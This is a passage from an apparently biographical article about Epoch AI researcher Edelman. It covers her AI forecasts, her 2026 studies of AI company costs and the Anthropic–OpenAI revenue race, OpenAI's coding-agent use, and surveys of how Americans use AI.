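Sevilla predicted that by 2030 an AI would have done most of the work of solving a famous problem in mathematics or physics, with human experts pointing it in the right direction. Sevilla gave the Riemann hypothesis as an example but said it might be a different problem. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is about the zeros of a function that governs how the prime numbers are distributed. It was among the best-known open problems in mathematics.

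Edelman said she "would not be that surprised" if AI solved it within five years, though she added that she was no mathematician. She reasoned that AI had turned out to be especially good in fields where answers can be checked and where the work is mostly one person thinking very hard, without much contact with the outside world.

A proof found with AI settled the question in November 2026, about 14 months later. Edelman had named the right problem and given a plausible reason, although "not that surprised" is compatible with quite a low probability. Both she and Sevilla were too cautious about how much compute it would take. They were discussing a model trained with a thousand times more, and even fivefold annual growth would have produced only about a sixfold increase by then. Other measures at the time also gave little sign that such a result was close. In January 2026 Epoch AI reported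 that all models together had solved 17 of the 48 private problems in the hardest tier of its FrontierMath benchmark.

Edelman had hoped that people would compare results like this with the modal world after two years. She thought AI would look far more impressive by then even if progress was slow, which would tempt people to conclude that everything was moving faster than expected. By that standard, the proof is strong evidence about mathematics but much weaker evidence about work whose results are hard to check.

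### All cognitive work by 2035

When Sevilla asked when AI would be able to do every cognitive task as cheaply as a human, Edelman said that she usually answers 2035, with a 90% interval from 2027 to 2045 or 2050. Sevilla thought 2034 was the most likely date. He assumed that a thousandfold increase in compute by 2030 would bring a leap like the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4, and that the hardest tasks would then need perhaps a hundred times more compute. Edelman gave no calculation, and joked that she had put about as much effort into her date as Sevilla had into his.

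Sevilla's median was perhaps a decade later than 2034, because there seemed to be more ways for progress to slow down than to speed up. Edelman thought her own median was closer to the modal date. She put the chance of the much faster scenarios below 50% but spent much of her time on them, because she thought they mattered most for anyone deciding what to work on now.

She also said her whole timeline could be wrong, depending on whether better algorithms come mainly from running large experiments. She thought they probably do, in which case algorithmic progress will slow when growth in compute does. If researchers can instead find better algorithms mostly by thinking, then automated researchers could produce superintelligence almost at once, and she would not want to predict anything after that. Kaplan has since written that algorithmic progress accounts for most of the recent growth in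 capabilities, but also that compute is perhaps the most important resource for AI research. This makes algorithms more important than a simple extrapolation of compute would suggest, but Edelman's question remains open because better algorithms may themselves depend on compute.

Edelman first suggested that a thousandfold increase in the number of researchers, most of them AIs, could very quickly move technology ahead by a decade or two. Sevilla found that wild. Edelman then partly withdrew the claim, saying that the average field might gain about three years and a few might gain ten. They agreed that it was reasonable to expect economic growth of around 10% a year by 2035, compared with about 2% in recent decades.

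### Robots and jobs

Sevilla saw robots as the main obstacle to faster growth than that. Epoch had estimated that Americans spend only about 30% of their working time on tasks that can be done remotely, and matching human labor in the rest would take billions of machines. Edelman was less sure that physical work would lag so far behind. She thought that before the robots arrived, AI could guide unskilled people through skilled manual work, for example by showing them on a phone what to do with their hands. That might greatly increase manufacturing, including that of robots. Sevilla guessed that it would raise robot production by perhaps half, because new workers would still need machines to work with.

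She also argued that companies could make up for slow experiments by running many at once. She estimated that a million parallel experiments would be worth only a six- or sevenfold increase in speed. This is a poor return on tens of billions of dollars, but a company earning hundreds of billions might happily pay for it.

Edelman estimated that humanoid robots then cost between $100,000 and $1 million, and they were worse than people at most things. The interest alone on buying one exceeded the minimum wage. But if a capable robot cost $100,000, $100 billion would buy a million of them. If those proved useful, investors might spend $1 trillion and then $10 trillion, enough for 100 million robots. Edelman thought this could take three years from the first 10,000 robots. Sevilla objected that spending $10 trillion in one year would still be enormous in 2035. They arrived at a very large robot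 workforce by 2038, and Edelman said that her forecasting fails by 2040.

She expected high unemployment well before that. She also expected wages to fall even in the jobs that survived, because AI would let unskilled people do skilled work. She thought governments could respond quickly, as the United States did when it passed a stimulus of several trillion dollars during the Covid pandemic. She also thought AI would become a dominant election issue before 2030. In another interview, she and David Owen, also of Epoch, appeared on a podcast run by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. The episode summary, a16z's *The 2045 Superintelligence Timeline*, credits them jointly with forecasting that 10% of current jobs will vanish this decade.

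### Whether AI spending is a bubble

The same summary raises the possibility that AI is history's biggest bubble but reaches no conclusion. Edelman explained AI investment most fully in the conversation with Sevilla. Investors don't know whether AI deserves billions or trillions of dollars, she said, and a mistake of that size could ruin them. The British railway boom and the dot-com boom posed similar problems. A cautious investor therefore looks at what AI earns now, assumes it will keep growing at the same rate for another year or two, and builds for that.

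Sevilla turned this into two rules and named them "Yafah Math". The first is that annual investment in AI is about ten times the industry's annual revenue. The second is that each tenfold expansion of infrastructure takes a year longer than the last, so a thousandfold expansion takes six years (one, then two, then three) and the next tenfold takes another four. Edelman accepted both rules as very approximate.

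This was also her main disagreement with GATE, Epoch's own model of AI and the economy. In GATE, investors act on the probabilities of different futures, and over a fifth of the economy's yearly output can go back into AI. Edelman thought that real investors wait for results. If so, a bubble would be less extreme, because investors would not spend trillions on theory alone, but one could still happen. If investment is ten times yearly revenue and revenue then stops growing, the industry has spent ten years' revenue on equipment that loses value quickly.

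a16z credits both guests with the view that supposed energy bottlenecks are really companies complaining about paying twice the usual price for electricity. Edelman's 2023 figures support this on price, since electricity was about 2% of the cost of GPT-4 and paying double would have added only another 2%. Delay is a separate problem because chips bring in no revenue while they wait for power, and Edelman had given slow data center construction as a reason to expect slower growth.

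## Company finances, surveys of AI use and the strategy post in 2026

In February 2026 Edelman and Luke Emberson, also of Epoch, published two data insights, one estimating what AI companies spend their money on and the other projecting when Anthropic would earn more than OpenAI.

### What AI companies spend

The first study covers Anthropic and two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai. Its main finding is that compute makes up 54% to 62% of their costs and staff less than 25%, although AI companies pay some of the highest salaries in tech.

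MiniMax and Z.ai had gone public in January 2026 and had to publish detailed accounts, so Edelman and Emberson could take most of the numbers from those. Anthropic was still private, so they reconstructed its costs from a few figures in The Information, a technology news site. Anthropic expected to lose $5.2 billion in 2025 on revenue of $4.5 billion, so its expenses were about $9.7 billion. It had spent $4.1 billion on training models, which they counted as research compute. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers, was 40%. Serving customers therefore took 60% of revenue, or $2.7 billion, all of which they counted as inference compute. The remaining $2.9 billion covers staff and everything else.

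The figures that Epoch AI published with the study give these shares of total expenses:

| | Anthropic (2025) | MiniMax (January–September 2025) | Z.ai (January–June 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4.5 billion | $53 million | $27 million |
| Total expenses | $9.7 billion | $314 million | $312 million |
| Research compute | 42% | 45% | 59% |
| Inference compute | 28% | 12% | 3% |
| Staff | 30%, including other costs | 15% | 23% |
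| Other | | 27% | 15% |

The headline fits compute's share at MiniMax (57%) and Z.ai (62%), but not at Anthropic (70%). The 54% in the headline was presumably an earlier estimate for Anthropic. The claim about staff is secure only for the two Chinese companies, because Anthropic's salaries can't be separated from its other costs in these figures.

Edelman and Emberson called the Anthropic estimates somewhat speculative. The reported loss excludes depreciation, the yearly fall in value of a company's equipment, so it would leave out the cost of any chips Anthropic had bought. The direct cost of serving customers can also include expenses such as customer support, which would make the inference figure too high. Neither problem seems large enough to change the main result, because compute costs more than twice as much as everything else combined.

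All three companies earned more from customers than they spent on inference, so their losses came from research and other costs. By the study's figures, Anthropic spent two to three times its revenue, MiniMax about six times and Z.ai almost twelve times. A newsletter version of the study, Epoch AI's *In both China and the US, compute makes up more than 50%*, incorrectly put expenses at two to three times revenue for all three.

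Edelman's 2023 report put staff at 18% of the cost of GPT-4, but that share is not comparable with these figures because it is based on the full purchase price of the hardware, while these are based on expenses over a period.

### When Anthropic would pass OpenAI

The second study compared the companies' annualized revenue, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, such as one month's revenue times twelve. Edelman and Emberson collected company statements and press reports from the time each company first passed $1 billion, and fitted a constant growth rate to each company's figures. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's revenue had grown by a factor of 3.4 a year and Anthropic's by a factor of 10.

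If both trends continue, the smaller company catches up when its faster growth has made up for the initial gap:

Years to crossing = ln(OpenAI revenue ÷ Anthropic revenue) ÷ ln(Anthropic's yearly growth factor ÷ OpenAI's yearly growth factor)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. At the start of 2026 the two companies had a combined total of about $30 billion, according to Epoch AI (2026), and Anthropic's share was slightly under a third. With round figures of $20 billion and $10 billion, the top of the fraction is ln 2, or 0.69, and the bottom is ln(10 ÷ 3.4), or 1.08. The wait is then 0.64 years, so the companies would be level in late August 2026, at about $44 billion each. Edelman and Emberson's own fit gave $43 billion and a date of August 2026, with a 90% interval from February 2026 to April 2027.

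They also found weak evidence that Anthropic's revenue growth had slowed. They used a breakpoint fit, which fits one exponential trend before some date and another after it, using the date that best matches the data. Two growth rates will always match the data at least as well as one, so the comparison has to penalize the more complicated model. Even with the penalty, the data favored a change in July 2025 by about seven to one, with revenue growing 7 times a year since then. At that rate, the bottom of the fraction is ln(7 ÷ 3.4), or 0.72, and the wait is 0.96 years. That is about 50% longer than the earlier estimate, whatever the starting revenues are, and it moves the crossing to December 2026.

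The companies expected to grow more slowly. OpenAI was reportedly budgeting for growth of 2.2 times in 2026, and Anthropic for at most 4 times. At those rates, the formula puts the crossing in about March 2027. Epoch AI called its extrapolation an aggressive way to forecast revenue.

The forecast was not aggressive enough. In April 2026 Anthropic announced annualized revenue of more than $30 billion, up from $19 billion about a month earlier, as Muppidi reported in The Information. OpenAI had passed $25 billion at the end of February. Anthropic's revenue had more than tripled since the end of 2025, and even at a growth rate of 10 times a year, tripling would have taken almost six months. Anthropic overtook OpenAI about four months before the central estimate, though within the 90% interval, and the apparent slowdown had not lasted. Anthropic had also underestimated its growth, projecting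 in mid-December that it would reach $32 billion by the end of 2026.

It is less certain that Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI in April, because the companies count sales differently. Peers, in *Anthropic's Revenue Growth Suggests OpenAI Is Overvalued*, complained that annualized revenue was not exactly what investors needed and wished both companies would go public soon and have to publish proper accounts. By September Anthropic expected to exceed $65 billion and OpenAI $40 billion. According to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026), the two companies annualize their sales in roughly similar ways and differ most in how they treat some sales through cloud partners. Anthropic counts such sales in full, including the partner's share. If a customer pays a cloud company $100 to use a model and the cloud company keeps $20, Anthropic counts $100 as revenue, while counting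 only the developer's share would give $80.

Under Anthropic's accounting method, OpenAI's $25 billion from February would have to be about 20% higher to match the $30 billion that Anthropic announced in April. By September, the increase needed was more than 60%. Muppidi thought Anthropic was probably ahead in April even after allowing for some of the differences. If the right adjustment was larger than 20%, Anthropic overtook OpenAI later than April on equal accounting, though probably before September. The projection used the figures as the companies reported them, so April is the fair date for judging it.

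### Coding agents at OpenAI

*Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* (Edelman and Emberson, October 2026) measured how much OpenAI's researchers used coding agents, which are AI systems that write, run and correct programs with little supervision. Edelman and Emberson valued this use at API prices, the list prices that outside developers pay to use a model.

OpenAI had published such figures a month earlier. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the median researcher was using more than $600 of inference a day by mid-August, and a researcher at the 90th percentile was using more than $7,000. Willison (2026) described a chart in which the median was close to zero in February, reached about $150 by June, stayed there into July and then climbed steeply. A single growth rate would fit that curve badly. A breakpoint fit makes sense here because it estimates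 the recent rate only from the period after the change.

This method's weakness is that the recent period was short. Willison guessed that the jump came when staff got access to the model that OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra. If so, the curve might have been a single step to a new level. But OpenAI's November follow-up, *Research acceleration* (2026), put the median at $2,400 a day. That is two more doublings in two or three months, so growth continued at nearly the same pace. It can't continue for long, because doubling every month for a year would take $600 a day to about $2.5 million.

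The word "spending", which Epoch AI also used in the study's title, is slightly misleading because OpenAI runs its own models and does not pay list prices for them. The dollar figure is a way of adding up use of different models, and it also rises if researchers do the same work with a more expensive model. But prices don't explain the whole increase, because token use grew too. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found that the median OpenAI researcher generated more than 50 times as many tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025, a doubling every five or six weeks.

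Agent use can grow faster than research output, because a researcher can run several agents at once on the same problem and throw most of the results away. OpenAI estimated that by mid-August its agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day worked by a person, but people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks the agents completed successfully. OpenAI expected research to speed up less than these measures suggest, because whatever agents do worst becomes the bottleneck, and experiments still need compute. The agents' success rates grew much more slowly than their use. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents working unaided succeeded an estimated 23% of the time in March and 46% in October.

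### How many Americans use AI, and how often

Most of Edelman's other work in 2026 was on surveys of American adults, done with Caroline Falkman Olsson, Amreeta Das and Jaeho Lee. The polling company Ipsos ran the surveys on its KnowledgePanel, an online panel it recruits by sampling home addresses. This avoids a common problem with online polls that rely on volunteers, who may well use more AI than other people.

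About half of the 2,021 adults surveyed in the first wave, in early March, had used an AI service in the past week. The margin of error was 2.2 percentage points at the 95% level (Ipsos, 2026). Some companies build AI into products that people already have, so respondents who selected Google Gemini, Microsoft Copilot, Meta AI, Grok or Perplexity were also asked how they had reached it (Epoch AI, *Polling on AI usage*, 2026). The same kind of ambiguity about how people use AI had caused problems for Edelman's 2023 offer to bet on monthly AI use.

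Falkman Olsson and Edelman used these answers for an April report on AI at work. According to its title, half of employed AI users now use AI for their jobs, but Epoch AI explains that, among employed people who had used AI in the past week, half used it at least as much for work as for personal tasks. The other half used it mainly for personal tasks, but some of them may also have used it for work, so the share who use it for work at all could be higher than half.

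In another April study, Edelman, Falkman Olsson and Lee reported that use of Claude had risen by over 40%. The share of adults who had used it in the past week was 3.0% in the first of three waves, 4.4% in the second and 4.3% in the third. Epoch AI found a statistically significant rise only for Claude, with a p-value of 0.0448 on a one-sided test. This is weak evidence, because the p-value is just below the 0.05 threshold and the test ignored the possibility of a fall. The survey also covered at least seven services, and seven independent tests would produce at least one such result about 30% of the time even if no service had really grown. The low level of use is more informative than the rise. Only about one American adult in 25 had used Claude in the past week around the time that Anthropic reported more revenue than OpenAI.

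The largest change in the surveys is in frequent use. Das, Falkman Olsson and Edelman (2026), in *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled*, found that the share of adults who used AI on at least six days a week rose from 8% in March to 19% in August. Sampling error cannot explain this rise, because the margin of error is a little over one point for a result of 8% in a sample of about 2,000, and would be about two and a half points for the August figure even with a sample of 1,000.

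The measured level of daily use depends heavily on how pollsters ask. Pew Research Center's *About a quarter of U.S. adults use chatbots daily* (2026) reports that 24% of adults described themselves as daily users in a February survey, three times Epoch's figure for March. Pew asked people how often they use chatbots, while Epoch asked about days of use in the past week. Someone who considers themselves a daily user but skips a weekend would count in Pew's figure but not in Epoch's. The rise from March to August is more trustworthy than either level, as long as the question stayed the same, but two polls can't show whether growth was steady or sudden.

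Epoch can't easily extend this comparison because it changed some of the questions in October, when it started a monthly survey with 2,015 adults in the first wave. The October edition of Epoch AI's *Polling on AI usage* (2026) replaces "past week" with "past 7 days", and its highest answer is "5 or more days", so it can't separate people who used AI on six days from those who used it on five. It also defines AI services as consumer products such as ChatGPT and Claude, so having a bank that sorts its mail with a language model doesn't count as using AI.

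### Work handed to AI, and cyber incidents

In August, Falkman Olsson, Edelman and Das reported that one in five American workers has AI do work they once gave to a coworker or contractor. Ipsos (2026) screened 1,747 adults between 10 and 19 July, questioned the 1,106 who had jobs, and later removed three of them for poor-quality answers. The margin of error is 3.0 percentage points, so the true share is probably between a sixth and a quarter.

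This question measures the replacement of human labor more directly than asking whether people use AI at work, but it counts workers rather than hours. A manager who stopped hiring a translator and an employee who no longer asks a colleague to proofread emails would both count toward the one in five. The people who used to get the work were not necessarily worse off, since they may have had plenty of other things to do. A single survey also can't show how fast the share is growing.

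In *US adults are no more likely to face cyber incidents* (2026), Falkman Olsson and Edelman looked for harm from AI in a similar way. They compared polls from June, when Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5, and September, and found no detectable increase in the share of adults who had experienced a cyber incident.

The finding suggests there was no large rise, but the title overstates the evidence. If each poll had 2,000 respondents and 10% reported an incident in June, the September figure would have to reach almost 12% for the difference to be statistically significant, so the polls could miss an increase of more than a tenth. People also can't report break-ins they haven't noticed, and attacks on companies may never affect them personally. The comparison might also miss an increase caused by better AI if it began before June or came and went between the two polls. Later in October,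 Edelman and five co-authors published a report on a possible cause of future incidents. They found that AI can turn published software security fixes into working attacks before users receive the update.

### The ChatGPT usage explorer

All of these surveys depend on people remembering what they did. The ChatGPT usage explorer, which Das, Edelman and Falkman Olsson introduced on 1 October, avoids this problem by using 8.3 million messages from 5,000 Americans on the panel of YouGov, another polling company. Epoch AI reports that the median active user sent 14 messages a month in 2023 and 36 in 2025, and that the top 10% of users sent 63% of all prompts.

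Because use is so concentrated, counts of users are a limited measure of how much people use AI. The near-daily users in the Ipsos polls may include people who ask one question each morning and people who have ChatGPT open all day. A small number of heavy users could account for most of the growth in total use without changing the share of adults who use AI.

The explorer covers only ChatGPT use in the United States, so a person who switches to Claude appears to have stopped using AI. Its 5,000 panelists may differ from other Americans, particularly if people who are comfortable sharing their records are also more comfortable with AI. The figures for active users exclude anyone who has stopped, which can raise the median even if nobody sends more messages. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describes the source as metadata, meaning information about messages rather than their text. A long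 message that delegates an afternoon's work therefore counts the same as one that says "thanks", which makes the data poor evidence of how much ChatGPT helps people, though good evidence of how often they use it.

### Chief Strategy Officer

Edelman was still running Epoch AI's data work in September 2025 and later became Chief Strategy Officer. She held the new post by late 2026, since the staff page that gives her this title also lists the security report of 29 October. The page doesn't say when she started or describe the job. It lists ten of her publications from 2026, all written with colleagues.
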